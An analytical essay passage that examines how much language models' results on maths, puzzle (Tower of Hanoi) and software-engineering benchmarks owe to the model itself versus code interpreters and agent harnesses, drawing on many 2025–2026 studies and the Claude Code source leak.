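Li and colleagues' results are much less favourable to tools. Among the models they compared with 1.5 billion weights, the best text-only model, which was trained with reinforcement learning, averaged 56.3 percent on five mathematics tests. Their own two models, trained with both reinforcement learning and Python, averaged 56.4 and 58.3 percent, and an earlier model with Python averaged only 48.5 percent. The training data differed, so this is not a controlled experiment either, but it shows that a good text-only model can match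 a worse-trained one with an interpreter.

The more consistent benefit was shorter answers. On the AIME, training on examples of efficient tool use reduced token use by about 30 percent for a model with 32 billion weights and 50 percent for the small one. Bai, Min and colleagues' main model averaged 34.4 percent on three hard tests with about 1,700 tokens per answer, while Qwen3-8B, limited to 10,000 tokens, got 33.0 percent with about 9,700.

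### When code helps and when it doesn't

Lin and Xu found that Python helped even with problems that involve little calculation. They had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rate each Omni-MATH problem from 1, for problems that computation can't solve, to 5, for a direct application of a textbook algorithm. The advantage was largest on the most computational problems, but with 256 attempts, the model with Python was still about nine points ahead on the least computational ones.

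Lin and Xu conclude that the interpreter is more than a calculator. In one of their transcripts, for example, the model had to find the largest number λ with a certain property. It guessed √3 from a simple case, used Python to check several other cases, found no counterexamples, and then turned to algebra.

They describe the last stage as constructing a rigorous proof, but the algebra is wrong. It treats a term as positive that is negative in the model's own simple case, and it reaches a false conclusion about all cubic equations of this kind. A checker that compares only final answers would miss these errors. So some of the nine points may come from using Python to test guesses rather than from better abstract reasoning. Testing guesses is useful, and mathematicians do it too, but it is not the same as being able to prove the result.

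Bai, Min and colleagues found large gains from code in algebra, number theory and combinatorics, but only marginal ones in geometry, even after reinforcement learning. They explain that success in geometry depends on setting up the right picture of the problem, and that precise calculation doesn't help if that picture is wrong.

Code that runs without errors can also mislead a model. In a sample of 960 answers to AIME problems, 36.0 percent of the wrong answers contained only code that ran successfully. Bai, Min and colleagues think models tend to accept such output without checking it further. But 39.4 percent of the right answers included at least one program that crashed, and in some of these the model used the error message to correct itself.

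Overall, answers are still more likely to be right when the code runs. By their figures, about 49 percent of answers in which every program ran were right, compared with 26 percent of answers with a crash. Part of that difference is probably because harder problems lead to both more crashes and more wrong answers.

Reasoning models can have the opposite fault and rely on code too little. Li and colleagues gave an interpreter to DeepSeek R1, which had learned to reason mainly in text. It often worked through long calculations in text before writing any code, then checked Python's arithmetic the same way. Adding one sentence at the start of its reasoning that suggested several Python calls increased the share of problems on which it used code from 50 to 90 percent. To correct the other habits, the researchers inserted hints into 30 worked examples, including an instruction not to doubt Python's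 calculations, and trained models on them. They kept the checks on whether the program was right for the problem, which an interpreter can't guarantee.

Payoungkhamdee, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Extrinsic and Intrinsic Properties for Effective Reasoning with Code Interpreter*, studied whether models do better when they reason for longer before writing code. When a model was about to end its reasoning, they replaced the closing marker with a word such as "wait" to make it continue. This improved results on mathematics, ordering and optimisation problems, but had mixed effects on spatial, logical and search problems. All the runs used code, so the experiment doesn't measure the benefit of code itself. The findings still fit the geometry result, because longer reasoning helped most where the problem was easy to express as a calculation.

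The stronger models also more often checked intermediate results, abandoned failed attempts and worked backwards from the goal. Training on examples of these habits improved two of three models. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gained 10.7 percent at the reinforcement learning stage, but Qwen3-8B did worse than with standard training. Models evidently differ in how well they can use an interpreter, even when they all have access to one.

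### Scores with and without tools

Humanity's Last Exam is the best-known test for which companies publish scores both with and without tools. Nearly 1,000 experts in more than 100 disciplines wrote its 2,500 questions. Code can help with the questions that require calculation, and web search can help with those that require obscure knowledge.

In July 2025, xAI announced that Grok 4 had scored 25.4 percent on Humanity's Last Exam without tools and 38.6 percent with them, according to Scientific American's *New Grok 4 Takes on ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’*. Grok 4 Heavy, a version that uses several agents at once, scored 44.4 percent. Scores with and without tools are also available for three Claude models from 2026. Those for Claude Opus 4.6 come from a comparison in a Hacker News thread started by be7a (2026), *System Card*. Those for Claude Mythos Preview, from April, appear in *Humanity’s Last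 Exam*, a web page about its results on the test, and those for Claude Mythos 5, from June, appear in Anthropic's *System Card* for that model.

| Model | Without tools | With tools | Gap in points | Gap as a share of questions missed without tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 25.4% | 38.6% | 13.2 | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40.0% | 53.1% | 13.1 | 22% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% | 7.9 | 18% |
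| Claude Mythos 5 | 59.0% | 64.5% | 5.5 | 13% |

The gap has shrunk by more than half, from about 13 points to 5.5. Some of this is unavoidable, because a model that answers more questions without tools leaves fewer for tools to help with. The last column adjusts for that, and by this measure there was no clear decline until Mythos 5. With 2,500 questions, a score can easily move by a point or so by chance, so the difference between the two Mythos models may not be meaningful. But the fall since Grok 4 and Opus 4.6 is too large to be chance.

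The gap also reflects more than access to tools. With tools, Mythos Preview could run code, search the web and open pages, and the harness compacted its context every 50,000 tokens so that it could use up to three million tokens in total. Some of the 7.9 points may therefore come from working for longer. The testers blocked sites known to discuss the exam so that the model couldn't look up leaked answers. If xAI was less strict, Grok 4's gap would be inflated by comparison.

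Comparing companies is difficult for other reasons too. Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* notes that the official leaderboard and many others leave out tools, and that people often mix scores on the full exam with scores on its text-only questions. In late October 2026, the highest score on LLM Reference's *HLE With Tools* was 70.0 percent, for the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro. Its developer, Moonshot, reported that score in its launch table, for the full exam at maximum reasoning effort. LLM Reference ranks scores with tools separately, so its list doesn't show how much tools contributed to the result.

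Tools can still matter elsewhere even if the gap on this exam is small. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, reports that Fable 5 scored 72.7 percent with an internal harness and 87.6 percent with Python tools on GDP.pdf, a set of 100 real-world tasks involving PDF documents. The model's headline score of 29.8 percent is a strict pass rate, apparently a different measure, so it can't serve as the score without tools. Python is very useful for extracting and adding up figures from a long document but can do little for a question about an ancient text.

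The scores without tools also change what we can conclude from the Grok 4 chart, which Marcus took as evidence of shrinking returns from training. Less than a year later, Mythos 5 scored 59.0 percent without tools, well above the 44.4 percent that Grok 4 Heavy had reached with tools and several agents. Training may have included a lot of tool use and reinforcement learning, so this doesn't show that larger pretraining runs alone would have been enough. But on this exam, better models raised the score without tools by 33.6 points, about two and a half times what tools had added to Grok 4.

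## What did the Tower of Hanoi experiments show?

Tools can turn complete failure on the Tower of Hanoi into a perfect score, which has made the puzzle a favourite example in arguments about what language models can do alone. By comparison, tools now add only a few points to the best scores on Humanity's Last Exam.

The puzzle has three pegs, with n disks stacked on the first and the largest at the bottom. The player must move the whole stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution moves the top n − 1 disks to the spare peg, then the largest disk to the third peg, and then the other n − 1 on top of it. This takes T(n) = 2T(n − 1) + 1 moves, or 2ⁿ − 1. Eight disks need 255 moves, 15 need 32,767, and 20 need more than a million.

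A program for it is short:

```
def hanoi(n, source, target, spare):
    if n > 0:
        hanoi(n - 1, source, spare, target)
        print("move disk", n, "from", source, "to", target)
        hanoi(n - 1, spare, target, source)
```

These five lines work for any number of disks. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves but leaves the procedure unchanged. The puzzle can therefore separate knowing a method from applying it without error, which most tests mix together.

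### Apple's experiment

The argument started in June 2025, when Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*. They tested reasoning models on the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles. In Checker Jumping, the player swaps a row of red checkers with a row of blue ones. In River Crossing, actors and their agents must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present. In Blocks World, the player restacks blocks into a given order.

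The models had to list every move and could not run code. A simulator checked the lists, and a single illegal move made the whole answer wrong. The researchers collected 25 answers from each model at each puzzle size and let the Claude and DeepSeek models write up to 64,000 tokens.

The experiments compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its thinking mode, and DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 with its ordinary model V3. On the easiest puzzles, the ordinary versions did as well or better and used fewer tokens. The reasoning versions did better on medium-sized puzzles. On the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning versions began to fail at seven or eight disks, and with more disks their accuracy fell to almost zero.

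Around the same point, the models began to write shorter chains of thought, although most were far from their token limit. When the researchers put the recursive algorithm in the prompt, accuracy still collapsed at about the same number of disks. They concluded that the models had trouble carrying out logical steps as well as finding solutions.

The models may already have known the algorithm, which would explain why supplying it didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues therefore repeated the test with Checker Jumping, a less familiar puzzle, and again saw no real improvement. But the algorithm they supplied was a backtracking search, which tries moves and undoes those that don't lead to a solution. A model following it still has to do all the searching, so this is a much less direct test of execution than the Tower of Hanoi.

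Some of the steep fall in accuracy is also to be expected, because errors compound and each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. A model that gets each move right 99 percent of the time would complete six disks in 53 percent of attempts, seven in 28 percent and eight in 8 percent. However, a constant error rate can't explain everything, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through more than 100 moves with 10 disks but made its first mistake before move 50 with 12.

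### Did the models run out of room?

In the best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, published within days, Lawsen (2025) estimated that each move takes about 10 tokens, so 64,000 tokens are enough for 12 disks, while 15 disks would take about 330,000. Apple had originally tested up to 20 disks, so failure on the largest puzzles was certain. Lawsen also pointed to a model that had stopped partway through a list and written that it was stopping to keep the answer short.

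Shojaee and colleagues removed the puzzles with more than 12 disks from their revised paper. But an eight-disk solution takes only about 2,550 tokens, or 4 percent of the token limit. Lawsen accepts in his own revised version that the collapse comes well before the limit, and suggests that the models chose to stop early. That doesn't fit the errors very well. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50, whereas a model that merely stopped early would leave an incomplete list with no wrong moves.

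*BeyondBench* (2025) gives an example of such an error. The small model Qwen3-4B, without a thinking mode, listed the first 22 moves for seven disks correctly. On move 23 it put disk 5 on top of the smaller disk 3. It should have moved the smallest disk, as the shortest solution does on every odd-numbered move. It continued with invalid moves until move 63, the right number for six disks, and then reported that it had finished. Seven disks need 127 moves.

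In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested the output-limit explanation by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, then starting a new prompt from the position it had reached. Each answer was short, but the model still began to fail at around eight disks. Two copies of the model that took turns and shared a memory did worse, and began to struggle at four disks. They mostly made legal moves but went back and forth without reaching the goal. Output limits therefore explain the failures on the largest puzzles, but not those at eight disks.

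Lawsen's other main objection was stronger. Apple had scored models on River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat for three, which have no solution. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues give the general rule that a puzzle with N pairs and a boat for k people is solvable only if k is at least 4 or N is at most 2k − 1. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved puzzles with as many as 100 pairs when the boat held four. Among solvable puzzles, it had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work. So the number of moves is a poor measure of a puzzle's difficulty.

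Apple's revised paper leaves out the impossible cases, although it describes them only as needing a larger boat. Shojaee and colleagues reply that their main finding stands because most of their models already failed with three pairs, a puzzle that takes 11 moves. That is a fair defence of the result for those models, but Gemini 2.5 Pro easily solved the puzzles with a two-person boat, including the one with three pairs.

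In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus calls the replies to Apple "weak sauce" and dismisses Lawsen's reply as an error-ridden joke generated by AI. Lawsen credits Claude Opus with most of the writing, and the revised version corrects a mistake in the token calculation, but Lawsen was right about River Crossing.

### A million moves without a mistake

In November 2025, researchers at Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin solved the 20-disk puzzle with a language model that made every move. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used GPT-4.1 mini, a fairly small model without reasoning training. Their system, MAKER, works like this:

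1. A program gives the model the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and asks for one move and the position that results.
2. The model answers the same prompt several times. The program discards answers that are in the wrong format or longer than 750 tokens, because long and badly formatted answers are more often wrong.
3. Once one answer is three votes ahead of every other, the program accepts it and puts the new position in the next prompt.

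Suppose the model gives the right answer with probability p, and its wrong answers all agree with each other, which is the worst case. If the winner needs a lead of k votes, the chance that the right answer wins is

P(right) = pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

With p = 0.999 and no voting, we would expect about 1,000 errors in a million moves. With voting at k = 3, the chance of a wrong move falls to about one in a billion, so the whole solution would have no errors 99.9 percent of the time. In the actual run, all 1,048,575 moves were correct.

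Meyerson and colleagues wanted to test only how the model executed a strategy, so it did not have to find one. With an even number of disks, the player can alternate between moving the smallest disk one peg along, always in the same direction, and making the only legal move of another disk. The model did not have to remember anything either, because the previous move and the current position determine the next move.

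Whether MAKER counts as a pure language model depends on the definition. The model solved the puzzle in text in the sense that no outside program worked out a move or checked whether one was legal. But a program stored the position between calls, selected the answers by vote and decided when to stop. The system was therefore a hybrid under a stricter definition that requires a single unselected stream of output and no outside controller.

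Voting works only if the model is right more often than it makes any particular mistake. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found that this condition holds for the Tower of Hanoi but not for Checker Jumping. They gave several reasoning models a solution strategy but no tools, and measured the error rate on each move. On the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, OpenAI's o4-mini was wrong at most 8 percent of the time on any move. On Checker Jumping, it made almost no errors on most moves but was wrong more than half the time on a few, and more votes can't fix those moves because the wrong answer wins the vote.

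Most mistakes on these difficult moves were copying errors. The model chose a legal move but left one checker out of a long row of the same colour when it wrote down the new board. Pushkin and Abbé think positions in the Tower of Hanoi are easier to copy because each disk has its own number.

To fix this, they had the model predict eight moves ahead whenever its answers for the next move disagreed, and combined predictions from neighbouring positions. This way, o4-mini solved Checker Jumping with 13 checkers of each colour, which takes 195 moves, in 76 percent of runs. Working strictly one move at a time failed beyond 11 checkers of each colour. Apple had reported that the models it tested collapsed on versions that take 24 moves, though they had to write the whole solution at once.

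The newest model in these tests was GPT-5.2, at low reasoning effort, and OpenAI has since released the GPT-6 series. The collapse point Apple measured in 2025 is therefore not a good guide to current models. In Sinha and colleagues' experiment, even GPT-5 could add up a list of 2,176 numbers with at least 80 percent accuracy. If a Hanoi move were as easy as one of those additions, that many steps would be enough to solve 11 disks.

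### A robot arm and two scores

Marcus also cites a 2026 Tufts University study, *The Price Is Not Right* (Duggan, Lorang and colleagues), as a conceptual replication of Apple's result. In the study, a neurosymbolic system solved a three-block version of the puzzle 95 percent of the time, and a neural network solved it 34 percent of the time. With four blocks, the neurosymbolic system succeeded 78 percent of the time and the neural network never did.

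Both systems controlled a simulated robot arm that had to pick up blocks and put them down, and neither was a text model. The neural network was π0, a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. The researchers fine-tuned it on 300 demonstrations of the game and then told it to "Play Towers of Hanoi". The hybrid learned the rules from 50 demonstrations of stacking. It used a conventional planner to choose the moves and small neural networks to carry them out.

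Most of π0's failures were physical. It repeatedly missed blocks and tried again. π0 succeeded on 87 percent of single moves, and the three-block puzzle takes seven moves. If each move had that chance of success, π0 would complete the puzzle 38 percent of the time, close to the 34 percent it achieved. The hybrid succeeded on 99 percent of single moves, which by the same calculation gives 93 percent. Physical errors alone could therefore account for nearly all of the gap between the two systems.

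Another test supports this explanation. The researchers trained a second version of π0 to follow step-by-step commands and gave it a perfect plan, but it did not complete a single three-block game. Planning seems to have mattered more with four blocks, where the version without a plan tended to repeat the movements for three blocks. But the version with the correct plan still failed every four-block game.

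In the part of the study closest to a test of text models, Duggan and colleagues showed GPT-5 pictures of the starting position and the goal and asked for a plan. Here, however, GPT-5 wrote the shortest possible plan in 84 percent of cases and an invalid one in the rest. Two much smaller models never wrote a valid plan. The puzzles were too small to show whether GPT-5 can plan hundreds of moves, but its results don't support the idea that a large language model can't plan a short game.

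The study is better evidence for hybrids in robotics. Training the hybrid used about one-eightieth as much energy as fine-tuning π0, and the hybrid could handle a fourth block without having seen a full game of any size. Marcus acknowledges that the hybrid was built for this task and that a general-purpose system would be better.

### Listing the moves or writing the program

Lawsen also changed the prompt for the 15-disk puzzle to ask for a function in the programming language Lua that would print the solution, rather than for the list of moves itself. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 did this with "very high accuracy" in under 5,000 tokens, although Lawsen ran too few trials for a precise figure.

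The function is text, so a model without tools can write it, but something has to run it to produce the 32,767 moves. The model may also be writing the function largely from memory, since the Tower of Hanoi is a standard exercise for beginning programmers.

Song, Yue and Zhang (2025), in *Thinking Isn’t an Illusion*, compared listing the moves with running a program, using the same models for both. They tested two DeepSeek and two Qwen models, five times at each size. In one condition, the model wrote code and then worked through it in text itself. In another, it wrote code and Python ran it. In a third, it could save notes and continue its answer over several calls. DeepSeek-R1 solved this many of its five attempts:

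| How R1 produced the moves | 7 disks | 9 disks | 13 disks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed them directly | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Worked through its own code in text | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Used a scratchpad over several calls | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrote code that Python ran | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The 13-disk list would not have fitted within R1's output limit, but the nine-disk list, at about 5,000 tokens, easily would. With nine disks, all four models failed every time in text and succeeded every time with Python. This fits Lin and Xu's argument that code saves tokens, except that the models failed in text long before they ran out of tokens.

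The results on the other puzzles are less reliable. Song and colleagues report that R1 with Python solved four out of five River Crossing puzzles at every size up to 13 pairs. But they also write that they kept Apple's boat sizes, which would make the puzzles with seven or more pairs impossible. Either they used a larger boat or their checker accepted wrong answers.

R1 failed in all five attempts to carry out the 511-move solution to the nine-disk Tower of Hanoi in text, but with Python it solved the puzzle in all five. The experiment therefore gives opposite answers to two reasonable questions, whether R1 could carry out the procedure in text and whether it could solve the puzzle by any available means.

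Shojaee and colleagues defend the ban on tools by comparing it to a mathematics exam. A teacher who asks students to integrate by hand already knows the answer and wants to see whether they understand the method. This is a good reason to test models without code, but listing hundreds of moves is a better test of accuracy than of understanding. The researchers also ask how a model that can't reliably carry out a sequence of steps could be expected to write complex code. For this puzzle at least, the models that failed to list the moves could write a correct program.

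Marcus concluded from Apple's results that language models are "no substitute for good well-specified conventional algorithms". Song and colleagues' results support him on execution, since Python perfectly performed a task that the models could not do in text, but the models had written the algorithm that Python ran.

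## Does next-token prediction explain how AI writes software?

A Tower of Hanoi program is a textbook exercise, but most software work involves unfamiliar code spread over many files, and programmers usually run the code to find out whether a change works.

AI systems write software in three different ways. A model can write a function in one attempt. It can write many versions while another program tests them and keeps one that passes. It can also work inside a project, where it runs the code, reads the errors and makes repairs until it decides the job is done. The model generates the code one token at a time in every case, but the second and third methods also depend on testing or running the code.

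### From one attempt to repeated repair

OpenAI's first Codex model, from 2021, has little in common with today's Codex agent except the name. It was a version of GPT-3 trained further to predict the next token in 159 gigabytes of Python code. OpenAI tested it on HumanEval, a set of 164 short problems that its researchers wrote by hand. Each prompt gave the start of a function and a description of what it should do. OpenAI checked the model's completions with unit tests, which compare a program's output with the expected output. GPT-3 solved none of the problems, while Codex solved 28.8 percent in one attempt and 70.2 percent at least once in 100 attempts.

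If every problem had been equally hard, Codex would have solved practically all of them within 100 attempts, given a 28.8 percent chance of success on each attempt. Evidently it often solved some problems and almost never solved others.

OpenAI measured how much the higher score depends on using tests to pick out a correct attempt. It used a second version of the model, tuned on correct standalone functions. This version solved 37.7 percent of the problems in one attempt and 77.5 percent when OpenAI used the tests to choose among 100 attempts. When OpenAI instead chose the attempt whose tokens had the highest average probability under the model, the score was 44.5 percent. Choosing by probability therefore added about 7 points to the single-attempt score, compared with about 40 for choosing by tests.

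Language models now solve most problems of this kind on the first attempt. In 2024, Anthropic reported that Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 92 percent of the HumanEval problems, and the benchmark no longer separates the leading models. The problems have been public since 2021, so the answers may have been in later models' training data. Even so, writing a short function from a clear description is now routine for a language model without tools.

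DeepMind's AlphaCode, from 2022, relied much more heavily on selection. It wrote up to a million programs for each problem in a programming contest. Another program ran them on the examples in the problem statement and threw out about 99 percent. The system then grouped the rest by how they behaved on further inputs and submitted at most ten. AlphaCode ranked, on average, within the top 54.3 percent of human contestants. Next-token prediction explains how AlphaCode wrote the programs, but not how the system chose which ones to submit.

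For work inside a project, the best-known test is SWE-bench, which researchers at Princeton introduced in 2023. It uses real bug reports and feature requests from open-source Python projects, and a solution counts if the project's tests pass afterwards. In 2024 the team behind SWE-agent, an early coding agent, tried GPT-4 Turbo on 300 of these problems in three ways:

| How GPT-4 Turbo worked | Problems solved |
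|---|---|
| One attempt, with files chosen by a text search | 2.7% |
| In a loop, with an ordinary command line | 11.0% |
| In a loop, with commands designed for a language model | 18.0% |

The special commands included a viewer that showed part of a file at a time and an editor that rejected changes with syntax errors. The same model solved about four times as many problems once it could explore the project and run code, and nearly seven times as many when it also had the special commands. Some of the first increase probably came from being able to look for the right files, so it doesn't measure the value of running code by itself.

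### How execution gets into the weights

Running programs can also shape a model during training, because a software project's tests can serve as the verifier in reinforcement learning. For example, to build DeepSWE, an open agent released in 2025, Agentica and Together AI gave the model Qwen3-32B about 4,500 programming tasks and rewarded changes that passed the tests. The model's score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems that people had checked for fairness, rose from about 23 to 42 percent.

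Attempts in which the model ran the code, noticed an error and fixed it were more likely to pass, so training made this behaviour more common. The model learned these habits by using tools and needs tools to apply them, so it is hard to credit its later performance to the model alone or to its tools alone.

Meta's Code World Model, released in September 2025, learned from execution more directly. Meta trained this model of 32 billion weights partly on records of Python programs as they ran, including the values of the variables after each step. Take this short program:

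```
total = 0
for i in [3, 4]:
    total = total + i
```

In simplified form, a record of it looks like this:

```
total = 0            total is 0
for i in [3, 4]      total is 0, i is 3
total = total + i    total is 3, i is 3
for i in [3, 4]      total is 3, i is 4
total = total + i    total is 7, i is 4
```

To predict the next token of such a record, the model has to work out what the interpreter would do. It can then write a record for a program it has never seen, without running an interpreter. This is still next-token prediction, but the training text comes from a machine following exact rules instead of from a person. Ordinary source code rarely shows these intermediate values, just as the answers in Bachmann and Nagarajan's path puzzle left out the backward search.

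The prediction can still be wrong, and predicting a loop of ten million steps would take far too many tokens. But the model can estimate what a change will do before anyone runs it. Meta also trained it on records of agents working in software projects and then used reinforcement learning, so its final scores don't show how much the variable traces helped. The model solved 53.9 percent of SWE-bench Verified with one attempt per problem, and 65.8 percent when it wrote several candidate fixes and used tests to choose among them.

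### The dispute over Claude Code

On 31 March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published about 500,000 lines of Claude Code's source code. According to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026), the company had bundled an internal debugging file into a routine update.

Marcus wrote in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* that the leak proved Claude Code is "NOT a pure LLM". He described its central 3,167-line "kernel", print.ts, as largely one big if-then conditional with 486 branch points and 12 levels of nesting. He thought McCarthy, Minsky and other founders of symbolic AI would have recognised it at once. He concluded that Claude Code is better because it is neurosymbolic, not because of scaling.

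The same figures appear in a Hacker News thread that treexs started after the leak. In it, the user mohsen1 explains that the 3,167 lines are a single function, runHeadlessStreaming, in a file of 5,594 lines. The 486 is the function's approximate cyclomatic complexity, a standard measure of how many different paths a program can take through a piece of code, which programmers use to find code that is too tangled. In mohsen1's view, this was the worst function in the codebase, and its contents belonged in at least eight separate modules.

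The file is named after the `--print` option, or `-p`, which Anthropic's documentation describes as a way to run Claude Code without a conversation on screen, for example in a script. *Inside Claude Code*, an unsigned walkthrough of the source, places print.ts in the layer that handles input and output for this mode. The code receives messages from another program, such as requests to interrupt the current turn, switch models or end the session, and acts on each according to its type. According to mohsen1's list, the big function also handles rate limits, logging in to Amazon's cloud, and installing plugins. An ordinary interactive session takes a different path through the program.

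Claude Code's central loop is in query.ts, not print.ts, and both modes use it, as 0xlumos also found in *Inside Claude Code's Source Code*. The if-then tests in print.ts mostly work out what kind of message has arrived and how to handle it. Any large program that accepts commands has code like this, whether or not it involves AI. *The Snake That Ate Itself* cites the same function as evidence of careless engineering, and Marcus himself calls the symbolic part of Claude Code "a mess".

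Marcus could have made a better case from other parts of the system. When the model runs a compiler or a set of tests, the result comes from a program that applies exact rules. Even the search for relevant code is symbolic. Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, read the source code of eleven harnesses, including Claude Code and Codex, and found none that searched code by comparing vectors from a neural network. The harnesses instead used tools such as text search, filename patterns and parsers. Marcus is therefore right that Claude Code is a hybrid system, but its public documentation already showed this by describing how it runs commands.

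His separate claim about why Claude Code is good could be true in two ways. The harness might contain methods for solving programming problems, or it might mainly give the model access to tools that any harness could provide.

### What the harness decides

*Dive into Claude Code* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a request to fix a failing test in auth.test.ts as its running example. Claude Code handles the request with a loop much like that of Codex. The model outputs a call to run the test, receives the error, and then outputs a call to read a file, make an edit or run the test again. The harness checks whether each call is permitted before executing it.

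This loop doesn't specify where the bug is likely to be or what the model should try next. As Liu and colleagues describe it, the model reasons about what to do, and the harness carries it out. They contrast this with systems in which developers set out the steps in a graph beforehand. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) finds the same broad design in OpenClaw, a personal assistant that works through messaging apps.

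Most of the remaining code does other jobs. For example, Claude Code has several layers of permission checks and can split a shell command into parts to check each one against the user's rules. Liu and colleagues cite an estimate by people who studied the leak that only 1.6 percent of the code is "AI decision logic". That figure counts lines of the harness and leaves out the model, where most of the decisions happen. It also doesn't measure how much each line contributes, and a short instruction to run the tests before finishing could matter more than 10,000 lines of display code.

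Barbaste and colleagues similarly conclude that most of the code in commercial harnesses is for safety, the user interface and extensions. Codex has about 1.1 million lines of code, including code for a voice feature and connections to other apps. About three-fifths of the code in OpenCode, a popular open-source harness, is for its interfaces and software development kit.

However, harnesses do control some things that affect how a model solves a problem. Compaction determines what the model can still read in a long session, and all five harnesses in *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) use it. According to *Inside Claude Code*, subagents in Claude Code normally work without extended thinking, mainly to save money. Poor compaction or the wrong thinking setting could make a good model do badly.

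Some harnesses also impose a working method. Barbaste and colleagues give several examples:

- Claude Code has an optional coordinator mode, in which one agent directs others through research, synthesis, implementation and verification.
- Aider checks every edit for errors and failed tests, and sends the model back to fix them up to three times by default.
- Hermes can refuse to let the model finish if it has changed code without checking the result.
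- Gemini CLI stops a run if the model makes the same tool call five times in a row.

These rules are symbolic and may well improve results, but they are general advice about working carefully that a manager might give any programmer. The model still has to diagnose the bug and write the fix. Hermes, for instance, can detect an untested change but cannot determine what the change should have been.

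### A harness of about 100 lines

If elaborate symbolic code were the main reason that coding agents work, an agent without it should do much worse. mini-SWE-agent, from the team behind SWE-agent, comes close to testing this. Its main loop takes about 100 lines of Python, and it has no planner or subagents. The model's only tool is the command line, and the full history stays in its context. The program runs each command and returns the output until the model finishes or reaches a limit on cost, time or steps.

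Barbaste and colleagues list the scores that developers had reported for SWE-bench Verified by spring 2026:

| Harness | Score |
|---|---|
| OpenHands | 77.6% |
| mini-SWE-agent | over 74% |
| Claude Code | 72.7% |
| Codex | 69.1% |

The table shows that a high score on this test doesn't require a large harness. It can't be used to rank the harnesses, because the developers used different models at different times. Claude Code may have scored lower than mini-SWE-agent only because it was tested with an older model.

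In 2024, GPT-4 Turbo solved 11 percent of a similar set of problems with a plain command line and 18 percent with SWE-agent's special commands. Later models did far better with the command line alone. A good model can now use standard tools to do much of what SWE-agent's designers built into those commands, such as viewing files in manageable pieces.

mini-SWE-agent is still a hybrid system, because it runs commands and returns their output. Its results count against the idea that Claude Code's if-then rules are the secret of its success, but not against the idea that coding agents need to run code.

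### Changing one part at a time

To separate the two effects, researchers have to hold one part fixed and change the other. The SWE-bench team does this for models by running them all in mini-SWE-agent. On its leaderboard for 2025, GPT-4o solved 21.6 percent of SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5 solved 65.0 percent, and Claude Opus 4.5 solved 74.4 percent. The harness was the same, so the gap of almost 53 points between GPT-4o and Opus 4.5 came from the models. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and Opus 4.5 from late 2025, so the gap reflects about a year and a half of progress.

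In December 2025, Epoch AI, a research group that runs many benchmarks, looked at the opposite change, keeping the model the same and switching the harness. On the same test, this made a difference of up to 11 percent for GPT-5 and up to 15 percent for the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking. That is much less than the gap between GPT-4o and Opus 4.5, but easily enough to reverse the ranking of two models from the same year.

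METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI systems can complete, found less of an effect. In February 2026 it compared its own general-purpose harnesses with two commercial ones, Claude Code (running Opus 4.5) and Codex (running GPT-5), and neither clearly beat METR's. The tasks have no user to consult and are scored by a program, so good permission prompts or a convenient display don't raise the score. Barbaste and colleagues found that much of a commercial harness serves those purposes, so METR's result is not very surprising.

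Improving a harness can raise scores, though. Barbaste and colleagues describe Agentic Harness Engineering, a system that automatically revises a harness based on its agent's performance. It started with only a command line and reached 71.9 percent on SWE-bench Verified. Changes to the tools, the long-term memory and the code between the model and its tools produced the improvement, while changes to the system prompt alone did not. The revised harness also worked with other families of models, so the improvements were not specific to one family.

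The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project led by researchers at Princeton, gives the clearest picture of how models and harnesses interact. The project runs the same models in different harnesses on the same tests. One of these is CORE-Bench, in which an agent receives the code and data from a published scientific paper and has to reproduce its results. The hard version has 45 tasks. In December 2025 the team compared CORE-Agent, a harness built for this test, with Claude Code:

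| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% | +36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% | +18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% | +14 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% | −9 |

Opus 4.1 was the best of the four models with CORE-Agent but the worst with Claude Code, where Opus 4.5 was the best by a wide margin. Anyone who tested these models in only one harness would have drawn the wrong conclusion about how they perform in the other.

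We can use these eight scores, which average about 50 percent, to estimate how much the model and the harness each matter. If we measure variation by squared distance from that average, the choice of harness accounts for about 31 percent of it and differences between the models' average scores for about 32 percent. The remaining 37 percent is interaction, meaning it depends on which model is paired with which harness. Some of the interaction is probably chance, because each score comes from only 45 tasks, but a swing from −9 to +36 points is too large to dismiss as chance.

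These shares apply only to this table. All four models came out within about six months of one another, which limits the differences between them. Adding GPT-4o would increase the models' share, and adding a harness that allowed only one attempt would increase the harness's share. Whether the model or the harness contributes more therefore depends on which ones are compared. The model usually matters most when the models were released years apart, but the harness can matter just as much when they are close rivals.

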